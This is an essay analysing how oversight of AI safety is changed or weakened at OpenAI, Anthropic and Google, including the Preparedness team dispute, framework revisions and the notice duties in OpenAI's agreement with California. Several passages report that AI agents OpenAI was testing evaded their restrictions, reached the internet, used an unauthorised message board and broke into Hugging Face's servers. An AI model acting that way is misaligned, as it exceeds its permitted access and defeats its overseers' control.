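- 11 to 13 July: AI agents that OpenAI is testing break into Hugging Face's servers.
- 16 July: Hugging Face discloses the intrusion.
- 20 July: OpenAI connects its agents to the attack, and it says so publicly the next day.
- End of July: OpenAI disbands the Preparedness team, according to the *Financial Times*.
- 17 August: other outlets are carrying the *Financial Times* report.
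- 18 August: OpenAI's denial appears.

The merger therefore can't have been a response to the attack. OpenAI had opened a security incident on 5 July, after its agents caused an outage in an internal system, but it says the leaders handling that incident didn't yet understand what the agents had been doing. The merger isn't a plausible cause of the attack either, since the agents had been getting around their restrictions since May. The reported end of Preparedness came about ten days after OpenAI admitted its part in the attack. Nobody outside the company knows when its leaders made that decision, so they may have planned it before they knew about the Hugging Face attack.

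### Did OpenAI disband Preparedness?

The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models and given the work to senior staff in existing teams, with different people responsible for areas such as biological risks and cybersecurity. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, added that nobody appeared to have lost a job, but that no single team now had a full view of the risks. The company reportedly described the change as streamlining ahead of its stock-market listing.

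A spokesperson then told Constantin's outlet, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said the company had "strong research leaders" for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain, "our head of safety". OpenAI gave the same statement to a second outlet, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). The *Financial Times* had not withdrawn its report when Constantin's article carried the denial. The article also acknowledged that the outlet should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing.

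The number of articles about the disbanding adds little to the evidence. ETV Bharat, Constantin, and Dent (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, all repeat the same *Financial Times* report, which relied at least partly on unnamed sources. The opposing account is a short statement from OpenAI, which has an obvious interest in the matter.

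In both accounts, different leaders handle different risks, but the accounts differ on whether the people involved still make up a team. OpenAI can truthfully say that Preparedness still exists if a team is just a set of people who work on related problems and share a boss somewhere above them. But its statement doesn't establish that Preparedness still had its own head, its own staff and joint responsibility for assessing a model's risks as a whole. In the statement, the company didn't mention Scandinaro, whom it had hired six months earlier to lead the team, or say who, if anyone, now combined the separate assessments into one judgement.

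I think the evidence establishes well that the team's work was redistributed, but not that the team was "disbanded". The redistribution matters more to someone relying on the team. Suppose a new model is somewhat risky in both cybersecurity and self-improvement, and the two risks together are worse than either alone. A single team would be expected to notice this, but two specialists in different groups might each conclude that the model was acceptable within their own field. Jain could combine their findings, but she was also responsible for the rest of the company's safety systems.

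The change also came during unusual turnover. Agarwal left in July, and the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left in August after less than a year, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). Axios also cites a Wired report of a "messy reorganization" among the teams overseeing alignment for the company's most powerful models. Some of the departing executives worked in sales and operations, and one source told Axios that the company was removing underperforming leaders. The departures therefore don't show that OpenAI was singling out safety, but many of the people who could have explained the old arrangements had left or were about to leave when the arrangements changed.

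### The case for spreading safety staff

OpenAI's leaders say that integration makes safety work stronger. Chen wrote in his memo that the company was training models faster and releasing them more often, which made safety harder to coordinate than ever before. He wanted safety staff to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, also defended the later changes. He said that the company's technical advances required more robust safeguards and that the restructuring would bring research, safety, security and model development closer together, according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*.

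A separate team that sees a model only when it is nearly finished can find problems but has little time to fix them, and by then everyone else wants to launch. The *Financial Times* reported in 2025 that OpenAI was cutting the time for safety tests from months to days, and OpenAI responded by pointing to its updated framework. If the final check lasts only a few days, it makes sense to involve safety specialists during training. A biologist who works beside the people building a model's biological knowledge will probably also learn more than one who reads their reports.

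The same closeness also makes it harder for safety staff to say no. A specialist inside a product or research group depends on that group's manager for pay and promotion, and the manager wants the model to ship. Integration gives safety staff more chances to influence decisions but may give them less power to block them. Which effect is larger probably depends on details that companies rarely publish, such as who can delay a launch and whether a specialist can appeal to someone above the manager.

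OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack gives a little support to both sides. In late May, one internal team noticed that an agent was using an unauthorised message board and that agents were reaching the internet, but the leaders who dealt with the July outage didn't know how significant this was. Chen could fairly cite this as the kind of coordination failure that integration is supposed to fix. A critic could answer that somebody needs to collect warnings from every part of the company, and that dividing Preparedness by subject makes this harder. The evaluations that led to the attack took place before either reorganisation could have had much effect, so the incident can't be used to judge how well the new structure works.

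A company could put specialists in every research group and also keep a small central team that receives their findings, writes one assessment of each model and reports to someone who doesn't run research. The dispute over Preparedness would have been much easier to settle if OpenAI had said whether it still had such a team and who was on it.

### What notice would have changed

In nearly all of these cases, outsiders learned of the change only after it had happened, from people who were willing to talk. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026 warned that staff might become less willing to speak openly about risks. According to Financial Express, OpenAI said that the researchers had broken its rules on sensitive information and that their dismissals had nothing to do with raising concerns. Whichever account is right, employees who see colleagues dismissed over the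 handling of information may hesitate to tell a reporter that their team has been dissolved.

Advance notice would still have been much more useful in some cases than in others. It would have done almost nothing for Google's council, which had no powers to lose and closed while the press was covering it. At OpenAI in November 2023, everyone involved knew that the directors were being pushed out, and the people with the most leverage wanted it to happen. Only a requirement for approval from someone whom the staff and Microsoft couldn't pressure might have kept the directors in place.

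A duty to report changes to the mandate of Axon's ethics board wouldn't have applied when Smith announced the drones, because the mandate hadn't changed. A duty to notify the members before overriding their advice might have helped. They would have had time to object publicly before the announcement, and Smith might have thought harder about the plan, which he dropped within three days.

Of the older cases, DeepMind Health is the most promising for a formal notice, because the hospitals were natural recipients and Google could not take over the service until they agreed to new contracts. The transfer took until September 2019, so DeepMind's public announcement gave the hospitals months to act. A formal notice could also have stated clearly what the reviewers had been able to do and who, if anyone, would do it next. The hospitals could then have made a replacement panel a condition of signing.

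For the internal teams at Meta, Twitter, Microsoft and Google, advance notice would mainly have replaced a leak with an official account. That would have had some value, particularly if the company had to say who would take over each task, because journalists and investors could ask a year later whether anyone was doing it. Notice probably wouldn't have saved the teams. Twitter was laying off about half its staff, and few outsiders had the power or inclination to defend a small research group.

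Advance notice would have made the most difference for OpenAI's Preparedness team. Without it, the public spent August arguing about whether the team existed. In a mid-July notice, OpenAI would have had to state whether the team would keep its head and staff, and who would be responsible for judging a model's risks as a whole. A thirty-day standstill would have kept the old arrangement in place while OpenAI investigated the Hugging Face attack. The recipient of the notice could also have asked whether this was a good time to divide up the team's work, though OpenAI might have had a convincing answer.

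## How have written mandates changed while the body stayed in place?

A company can also change an oversight body's written mandate while keeping its name and members. This happened to OpenAI's Preparedness team sixteen months before the argument over whether the team still existed. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from December 2023, gave the team the job of driving "the technical work and maintenance" of the framework. That included evaluating models, forecasting risks and reporting regularly to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). In February 2025, in an update for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) still described the team as working on potential catastrophic risks. The next version of the framework, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), came out that April and doesn't name the team. It refers to "our team" where it describes evaluations, and it makes "the safety organization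 leader" the SAG's partner in overseeing the framework. The twelve key changes listed in its change log don't include the loss of the team's written mandate.

The team kept working, and the omission may have been just tidying up. But because the framework no longer assigned these tasks to a named team, OpenAI could divide them among several leaders in August 2026 without amending the framework or visibly departing from it.

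### What OpenAI announced in April 2025

OpenAI published its revised Preparedness Framework and the reasons for the changes on the same day. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised a sharper focus on the most important risks and stronger requirements for safeguards. It had said in February that a revision was coming that year, but the public did not see the wording until it was in force.

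The change that drew the most attention concerned persuasion, which the company had previously tracked as a possible source of catastrophic risk. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported the next day that OpenAI no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. The company explained that the framework covers only "severe harm", defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It thought persuasion didn't fit that definition and mostly needed society-level solutions. It would address persuasion through its rules against political campaigning and its investigations of misuse.

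The SAG kept its members and procedures but no longer had a persuasion threshold to apply. OpenAI's reasoning is debatable, but the company listed the change, gave a reason and named the policies that would apply instead. It disclosed less in the case of the Preparedness team.

OpenAI also added a clause that lets it loosen safeguards without amending anything. If another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first judge that this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must stay more protective than the other developer. It must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly, though the clause sets no deadline for doing so.

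### The two OpenAI frameworks compared

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets new legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) wrote in that day's announcement that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks, so the new document didn't amend the old one. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, nevertheless calls the new document a "watered-down version", and the two texts support part of that description.

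| Subject | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | OpenAI "will work with third-parties" if it thinks a model needs deeper testing and testers are available | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" from outside experts |
| Models used only inside the company | Covers significant agents that substantially advance the frontier | Covers them "in some cases", for risks from circumventing oversight |
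| Safety Advisory Group | Approves threat models, judges whether a model has crossed a threshold, assesses safeguards, advises on release | Gives recommendations on whether risks are acceptable; may propose changes to the framework |
| Most dangerous level of capability | OpenAI halts development until it has specified adequate safeguards | OpenAI doesn't deploy the model until risks are acceptable; no explicit duty to halt development |
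| Scale of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Includes single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage |
| Publishing changes | No deadline | Changes and reasons within 30 days of a material update |

The newer wording on outside testing is weaker, though the older promise was never strong. The older "will" applies only after OpenAI has decided that a model warrants the testing, so if OpenAI never decides this, neither text requires any. But if the company's records showed that it thought a model needed outside testing, had testers available, and skipped the testing anyway, it would have broken the Preparedness Framework under the older wording. Under the newer wording, which begins with "may", the same records would show no breach.

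OpenAI's practice has since gone beyond what either framework requires. In November 2026 it signed agreements with the four outside assessors whose access critics had considered too narrow. One of them, METR, is to run two assessments focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI linked the programme to the voluntary White House accord. It could end the programme without changing either framework.

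The difference over internal models matters more, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were still in testing. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must assess important agents even if only its own staff use them, and it can choose to assess a model partway through development. The Frontier Governance Framework mostly covers models OpenAI has released. Its exception for models that circumvent oversight might well cover agents that break out of a test environment, but the words "in some cases" let OpenAI choose when the exception applies.

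The SAG's role is harder to compare. In the newer text, OpenAI justifies accepting a risk using recommendations from the SAG and external experts, "as available and appropriate". It isn't clear whether that qualification covers the SAG or only the experts. The text also refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework on how OpenAI governs deployment, and that appendix makes the SAG responsible for reviewing every deployment within its scope. OpenAI can therefore say that the SAG's job hasn't changed. But the reference protects the SAG only while the appendix stays the same, and OpenAI's leaders can rewrite the appendix after hearing the SAG's recommendation.

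The SAG reviews every proposed change to the Preparedness Framework, but it is only one of several groups and officers who may propose updates to the newer Frontier Governance Framework. The legal department runs that framework's update process, and material updates go to the SSC "for oversight".

The newer Frontier Governance Framework is stronger than the Preparedness Framework in some ways that "watered-down" leaves out. It applies to smaller disasters, has the better rule on changes, and brings back harmful manipulation, though only in an exploratory form. Its serious weakness is that it omits the Preparedness Framework's promise to stop development at the most dangerous level of hacking ability, even though both documents describe that level in almost the same words. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI risks penalties in California if it fails to follow the Frontier Governance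 Framework. The promise to stop is therefore in the document that OpenAI adopted voluntarily, and the company could drop it without changing the one it wrote for regulators.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic made a bigger change, and made it more openly. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force from 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause if a model became too dangerous for its safeguards. Anthropic now expects to hold back only if it has a significant lead over its competitors. In place of the pledge, it promised regular reports on its models' risks and a published roadmap of planned safety work.

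The company published the text with an explanation on the day it took effect. It mainly argued that a pause by one developer does little good if the others continue, and may let the least careful of them set the pace. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, added the argument about design flaws and defended the change at length under his own name. Outsiders could therefore debate the decision without first having to work out what had changed.

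Anthropic's board and the LTBT kept their roles in amending the policy, but version 3.0 gives them a less clear rule to enforce. Previously, a director who thought a model's safeguards were inadequate could have pointed to the pledge and asked for a pause. Now the director would first have to show that Anthropic was well ahead of its rivals, which is a matter of opinion and changes from month to month. The LTBT can still elect and remove directors, which is its strongest power.

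An announcement on the day a change takes effect is still too late for anyone who wants to object beforehand. Anthropic would probably have made this change even with earlier notice, because it had thought about its reasons and was willing to defend them in public. But a few weeks' notice might have improved the details, such as how the company would decide whether its lead was significant.

### The word "safely" in OpenAI's mission

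OpenAI's nonprofit changed the mission statement in its tax return for 2024, apparently without announcing it. American charities describe their missions in these annual returns, which the government makes public. In its returns for 2022 and 2023, the nonprofit gave its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In the 2024 return, which it filed in late 2025, the mission became "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". A scholar of nonprofit accountability noticed the difference and wrote about it in The Conversation in February 2026.

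A tax return only describes a charity's mission. The certificate of incorporation sets out its legal purpose, and the nonprofit has to file an amendment with the state of Delaware to change it. Editing the return doesn't change that purpose or take any power away from the board or the SSC. Checking whether the legal purpose has changed requires comparing versions of the certificate.

The shorter wording wasn't new in late 2025 either, since OpenAI had used it in its 2018 charter and in the first lines of its April 2025 Preparedness Framework. If the company was only copying into its tax return a sentence it had used for years, it is hard to accept the scholar's conclusion that OpenAI was explicitly signalling that profits now come before safety.

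The scholar has a better argument about accountability. Under the October 2025 agreement with California's attorney general, directors of OpenAI's business must consider only the mission when they decide safety and security questions. Those decisions are therefore judged against the mission's wording, and it is harder to hold directors to safety if the mission doesn't mention it. OpenAI could reply that AI can't benefit all of humanity if it is unsafe. That seems right for a catastrophe, but an implied safety requirement gives directors more room in ordinary cases, where they have to weigh a moderate risk against a useful product.

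### Google's list of forbidden uses

Google published its AI principles in June 2018, after thousands of employees had protested against a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage. The principles included four kinds of application that the company would not pursue:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm;
- weapons and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people;
- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms;
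- technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights.

On 4 February 2025 Google replaced the principles with a shorter set without such a list. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, introduced the new version in a blog post about the company's annual report on responsible AI. They wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology since 2018 and that democracies should lead its development in an increasingly competitive world. They didn't draw attention to the list's removal, but journalists reported it the same day.

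Google announced that it was changing the text, but readers had to compare the versions to find the most important change. Under the new principles, the company will develop AI where the likely benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks, with human oversight and respect for international law and human rights. In 2018 it applied a similar test to harmful technologies in general, but not to weapons.

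This affects the staff who review projects against the principles, whose team Google had already split up in January 2024. In 2024, a reviewer could reject a weapons project by pointing to the list. A year later, the reviewer would have had to argue that the project's risks outweighed its benefits, probably against colleagues who knew more about the benefits.

### When nobody updates the text

A mandate can also weaken when its text isn't updated to reflect changes around it. OpenAI promised to review the Preparedness Framework at least once a year and update it if necessary. Not For Private Gain found in September 2026 that the company hadn't updated it since April 2025, six months before the restructuring. OpenAI may have reviewed the framework and decided that it needed no update, but that seems hard to justify because the framework describes the company as it was before the restructuring.

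The 2025 text says the SSC belongs to "the OpenAI Board of Directors" and doesn't mention that OpenAI now has two boards, one for the nonprofit and one for the public benefit corporation. In that text, the committee can review decisions and demand reports, but only the full board can reverse a decision. Since October 2025, the SSC has been a committee of the nonprofit's board and can itself halt a release. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 correctly places the committee at the OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, but still refers readers to the outdated appendix for details of how deployment decisions work.

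The outdated text doesn't seem to have stopped the committee from using its powers. According to Not For Private Gain, the committee's chairman, Zico Kolter, testified in the lawsuit between Musk and Altman that the committee had formally asked for two models to be delayed and had met no resistance. The text is more likely to harm people outside the committee. An employee who is worried about a release and checks the framework to see who could stop it won't learn that the committee can.

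The framework also had nothing to offer when OpenAI most needed it. In April 2025 the company wrote that it had no models at the Critical level, its highest category of danger, and expected to update the framework before it reached that level with any model. It left the safeguards for such models unspecified and promised to halt development until it had specified them. Then events overtook the text:

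- On 7 August 2026 OpenAI concluded that its Astra model might have Critical hacking abilities.
- On 18 August, in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company set out new safeguards and said it would "evolve" the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described this as a rewrite that was already under way.
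- On 28 August it restarted its largest training run, according to Not For Private Gain.
- On 1 September, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, it confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level, with a link to its announcement of the April 2025 framework.

Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI should have drawn its safeguards from standards written in advance, rather than improvising them. OpenAI could answer that it did slow down, pausing some training for two weeks and holding many Astra workloads until they met the new requirements. It could also say that it kept its promise by specifying the safeguards in its August and September posts, though the framework doesn't make clear whether a blog post counts. Either way, OpenAI chose the standard for Astra while waiting to release Astra, when it had the strongest reason to choose a convenient one.

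OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the promised revision by mid-November 2026. On 28 September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". On 10 November, the newest entries on its *Safety* news page covered other topics, such as a tool for stopping AI workloads and protections for teenagers. The company's report on GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted at length in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, still uses the High and Critical thresholds.

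### Is old text worse than changed text?

The companies are right that fixed text goes out of date. OpenAI calls its framework "a living document", and the Hugging Face attack shows why it has to be one. OpenAI had built the framework mainly around the decision to deploy a model, but in 2026 the danger arose during training and testing. It has admitted that it didn't apply its monitoring to all training runs and other uses of models with tools, because it had concentrated on those it considered riskiest. Following the 2025 framework perfectly might not have been enough to catch the attack.

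Some parts of a written mandate are useful because they stay fixed. OpenAI measures a model's help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021, and its help with AI research against what OpenAI's researchers could do in 2024. If OpenAI updated those baselines every year, each new model would seem only slightly more capable than the last, and the company's Safety Advisory Group might never find that one had crossed a threshold.

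An outdated text also makes it hard to know which rules apply. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) states that the company's safety determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG, whereas the 2025 framework requires the SAG to review every deployment within its scope. The softer wording may only reflect that the post also covers decisions during training, many of which never went to the SAG before, or it may mean that the review of each release has become optional. An employee or regulator can't tell which from the two texts. OpenAI hasn't amended anything, so a notice rule that applies only to amendments wouldn't help them.

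## What must OpenAI tell the attorneys general?

OpenAI's nonprofit must notify California's attorney general before it makes a material change to the authority of its Safety and Security Committee (SSC). This duty is one sentence in paragraph 11 of the memorandum of understanding that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025) on 27 October 2025 (the California MOU). It is the closest existing example of an advance-notice rule for an AI oversight body. It is also one of the looser duties in the agreement, since OpenAI must give fuller notice, at least 21 days ahead, if it wants to move its headquarters out of California.

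### Why attorneys general had a say

OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024. That September, after an internal review, the company turned it into an independent board committee that could delay a model's release until the model met safety criteria, according to Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren*. Sam Altman left the committee, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chaired it. The directors set out its powers in a unanimous written resolution dated 15 September 2024.

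Three months later OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have left the committee with little to oversee. A new for-profit company would run the business, and the nonprofit would hire staff for charitable work in fields such as health care and education. The nonprofit would have had no control over the company beyond the rights of a minority shareholder, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025).

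The attorneys general of California and Delaware could intervene because the original OpenAI is a charity. California's attorney general supervises charitable assets, including those of out-of-state charities that do business in California. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). These powers come from charity law, so they wouldn't apply to an AI company that had never been a charity.

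Both offices reviewed OpenAI's plans for more than a year. Under pressure from them, OpenAI agreed in 2025 to keep the nonprofit in control, and the offices then negotiated the details with the company. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists the main concessions as protection for the charitable assets, priority for safety and a promise that OpenAI would stay in California. In return, California Attorney General Rob Bonta agreed not to object. The MOU has no end date, and both parties must consent in writing to terminate it. A state court in San Francisco settles disputes.

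### Who hears about which change

The nonprofit controls OpenAI's public benefit corporation (PBC) through special shares, called Class N, which carry the sole right to appoint the PBC's directors. Much of the MOU protects those shares. The duties that matter most for oversight are these:

| Paragraph | Change | Duty | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | The PBC amends its governance guidelines or its mission, sells material assets, creates certain new voting shares, or takes one of a few similar steps | The PBC gets the nonprofit's written approval | Before the change |
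| 9 | OpenAI materially amends the contract that gives the SSC its approval right | OpenAI gives the attorney general the amendment | "Promptly" |
| 11 | The nonprofit materially changes the SSC's authority | The nonprofit notifies the attorney general | In advance, with no number of days |
| 19 | The nonprofit consents to a change of control of the PBC, a new PBC mission, weaker Class N rights or a headquarters move | The nonprofit sends the attorney general written notice with all material facts | At least 21 days before it consents |

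The approval that paragraph 7 requires comes from inside OpenAI. The check would be stronger if the nonprofit and the PBC had different directors, but nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors also sit on the PBC's board. Most of the people who decide whether to approve a PBC proposal therefore also have a duty to the PBC. OpenAI doesn't have to tell the attorney general about the proposal unless it also falls under another paragraph.

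The approval requirement lasts only as long as the nonprofit holds its Class N shares, and its board may decide to give them up. Giving them up would probably count as a change of control and require 21 days' notice, but paragraph 19 doesn't mention it by name.

The SSC belongs to the nonprofit, but the PBC develops and releases the models, so the contract in paragraph 9 gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security. If OpenAI narrowed that right, paragraph 9 alone would let it make the change first and send the text afterwards. The change would normally also alter the SSC's authority, which would require advance notice under paragraph 11. But OpenAI could argue that paragraph 11 doesn't apply, because the committee's authority comes from the 2024 resolution and the contract only puts it into practice.

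### How the 21-day rule works

Under paragraph 20 of the MOU, every notice must include all the facts the attorney general needs to evaluate the change, and an incomplete notice doesn't count as filed. Suppose a notice under paragraph 19 reaches his office at 6 p.m. on Friday 4 December 2026. Because it arrives after 5 p.m., it counts as filed on Monday 7 December, and the nonprofit may consent on 28 December at the earliest. If the notice lacks a material fact and OpenAI supplies it only on 14 December, the earliest date becomes 4 January 2027.

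So OpenAI gains nothing by sending a vague notice early. The attorney general can also ask for more information and hire outside experts, and the nonprofit must pay their reasonable costs. The MOU doesn't name anyone to judge whether a notice is complete, so the court would have to settle any disagreement.

The attorney general has no express veto after the 21 days. The nonprofit must reimburse his costs of "making the determination", but the MOU doesn't define that determination or specify what happens if he decides against the change. To stop the change, he would have to use his wider powers over charities, for instance by arguing in court that the nonprofit's directors were neglecting their duty to the mission. He reserved all his rights in the MOU, so he keeps that option.

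The duty to report a new mission covers only the mission in the PBC's Delaware charter. OpenAI could therefore delete the word "safely" from its tax return, as it did in late 2025, without having to report the change. If the attorneys general had to argue that the mission still covers safety, they could cite Delaware's announcement, which describes the mission as including the "safe development and distribution" of the technology.

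### What paragraph 11 leaves open

Paragraph 11 contains none of this detail. The nonprofit must give "advance notice" of "any material changes to the SSC's authority", and the MOU doesn't define either phrase. Unlike notice under paragraph 19, this notice doesn't have to be in writing. If the board voted one evening to remove one of the SSC's powers, effective the next morning, a phone call that night would arguably be enough. A court might require notice early enough to be useful, but the attorney general would have to go to court to find out, and by then the change would probably have taken effect.

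It's also unclear whether the completeness rule applies to a notice about the SSC. The rule begins "Every notice to the Attorney General", which would include one. But the facts it requires are those needed to evaluate a notice under paragraph 19, and it immediately follows a passage about the 21-day requirement. Bonta could rely on the opening words and OpenAI on the rest, and OpenAI's argument seems slightly stronger. The duty to pay for outside experts is clearer, and it covers only transactions subject to the 21-day requirement.

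Neither paragraph requires anyone to publish the notices. Bonta could announce that he had received one, but if he didn't, the public might not find out that the committee had lost a power until the committee failed to use it.

Paragraph 11 begins with a promise, stronger than the notice duty, that the SSC "has and will continue to have" the authority to require safety measures, up to halting a release, even if a model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. So if the nonprofit took away the power to halt releases, Bonta could argue that it had broken the agreement, however much notice it gave. OpenAI could answer that a duty to report changes would be pointless if it weren't allowed to make any. The promise and the notice duty are consistent if the power to halt releases is fixed and the notice duty covers the committee's other powers. That reading gives Bonta something close to a veto over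 the most damaging change, but no court has tested it.

There may have been a good reason for a looser rule. The duty covers changes that strengthen the SSC as well as those that weaken it, and a fixed 21-day wait would delay any new powers OpenAI might want to give the committee after an incident such as the Hugging Face attack. But the drafters could have applied a waiting period only to reductions in the committee's authority.

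### What counts as a change to "authority"?

Abolishing the SSC ought to be the easiest case, because it would end the committee's authority. It would also break OpenAI's promise in paragraph 9 that the SSC will be a committee of the nonprofit. But paragraph 8, on how directors decide safety questions, refers to "any successor committee", so the drafters expected that OpenAI might one day replace the SSC. If the nonprofit's board closed the SSC and gave all its powers to a new committee, OpenAI could say that the authority was the same and only its holder had changed. That argument would be weaker if the powers went to the full board, where most directors also serve the PBC.

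A change of members is less likely to require notice. The MOU requires the chair to be a director of the nonprofit and not of the PBC, but it names Kolter as chair only at the time of the restructuring. The nonprofit could replace him with Paul Christiano, its only other director who isn't on the PBC's board, without telling anyone in advance. It could also replace the other members with people who would never delay a release. The committee's authority would stay the same on paper, as the nonprofit board's did when its membership changed in November 2023.

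A budget cut almost certainly wouldn't count either. Under paragraph 13, the PBC must give the nonprofit, free of charge, the staff, technology and other support it reasonably needs, and the nonprofit's board has the final say if they disagree. That gives the board a strong way to demand resources for the SSC, but the paragraph doesn't require the board to ask for any or to report that it has stopped asking.

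The committee's access to information has a similar weakness. As chair, Kolter may attend every PBC board meeting and must receive any safety information the PBC's board receives, but these rights don't help him if managers don't tell that board about an incident. Managers could therefore keep an incident from the committee without changing its authority or breaking paragraph 10, though the unpublished resolution and contract may give the committee further rights to ask for information.

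OpenAI could also narrow the committee's role by changing how it interprets "safety and security". Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI hasn't published its definition. If OpenAI decided, for example, that an internal training run wasn't a safety matter until it planned to release the model, the committee could lose much of its influence without anyone amending a document. Whether that was a "material change" would depend on what the resolution and contract had covered before. Unlike the public, Bonta could check this, because he is entitled to the contract and may have seen the resolution, since the MOU quotes it.

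### Delaware's version

Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings issued a statement of no objection on 28 October 2025, on condition that OpenAI accept a similar list of commitments. The SSC must stay with the nonprofit, keep its power to halt releases and have a chair who isn't on the PBC's board.

Not For Private Gain compares the two states' terms paragraph by paragraph and finds that the 21-day rule is nearly the same in both, except that only California receives notice of a headquarters move. In her press release summary, Jennings says she will receive "advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance" but doesn't separately mention changes to the SSC's authority. Taking away the committee's main power would be a significant governance change in ordinary language, but the wording of a press release doesn't determine what OpenAI has to report.

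Having two recipients is useful because if one attorney general is busy or sympathetic to the company, the other may still act. It also means OpenAI has to keep its account of a change consistent. Jennings has said publicly that her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom".

### The first year

The best evidence about the SSC's work came from a lawsuit, and OpenAI didn't volunteer it. In The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*, published shortly after the agreements, Kolter said they largely confirmed powers the committee already had. He wouldn't say whether it had ever halted a release, because its proceedings were confidential. He had to answer six months later, when he testified in Elon Musk's case against Altman. He said that besides making the two formal requests for delay, the committee had often asked for more information before its final review, which had also delayed models.

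Kolter's testimony is good evidence that the committee's power is real, because he was under oath and gave a number. But he was describing his own committee, and he didn't explain which models it had delayed or why. He also testified that nobody had resisted, so the most important case, in which the committee blocks a release the company badly wants, may not have happened yet.

The SSC's part in the crises of 2026 is unclear. OpenAI has said that the SSC is overseeing its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, but Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warning signs. In September, OpenAI held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope. The article doesn't mention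 the SSC, so the committee may have ordered the delay, agreed to it or had nothing to do with it.

Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI in November 2025 to publish the 2024 resolution, and in September 2026 it was still asking for the resolution and the terms of the contract. It also found no public sign that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the PBC. The SSC's members are part-time directors, and the nonprofit made its first full-time hires only in March 2026. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the PBC "does AI research and ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research staff, so it would be unfair to read this as a denial that the nonprofit has an oversight role, but his answer suggests that oversight was not the first thing he associated with it.

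The MOU gave OpenAI a year to appoint a second director who would serve only on the nonprofit's board, and Christiano joined on 9 September 2026, about seven weeks early. The campaign website *OpenAI Report Card* calls this the bare minimum and suggests it may have been a public-relations move after the Hugging Face attack. The attack may well have influenced the timing, but Christiano is a well-known safety researcher, and Not For Private Gain had asked for a director with relevant expertise. Some of the website's other claims are less reliable. It states that the MOU requires the nonprofit to staff the SSC properly, but paragraph 13 contains no such requirement. It also places the end of the Preparedness team before the attack, although the *Financial Times* reported that it came afterwards.

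The PBC must also publish a report on its progress towards the mission "at least annually", and it doesn't appear to have done so by late November 2026, thirteen months after the restructuring. The MOU sets no due date for the first report, so OpenAI could claim that it isn't late. Not For Private Gain calls for the report to explain how the SSC has used its powers, what staff it has, and how it learned of safety incidents, none of which the MOU requires.

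Not For Private Gain checked 20 commitments in September 2026, before Christiano's appointment. It rated OpenAI compliant on five and "presumed compliant" on eight, among them the 21-day rule and the SSC's contractual approval right. It had seen no sign of a breach, but outsiders can't confirm compliance. The group knew of no event that would have triggered the 21-day rule. Its entry on paragraph 11 covers the power to halt releases but not the duty to give notice, so the group hasn't assessed that duty. OpenAI may never have had to give such notice. If it has, the attorney general hasn't announced it.

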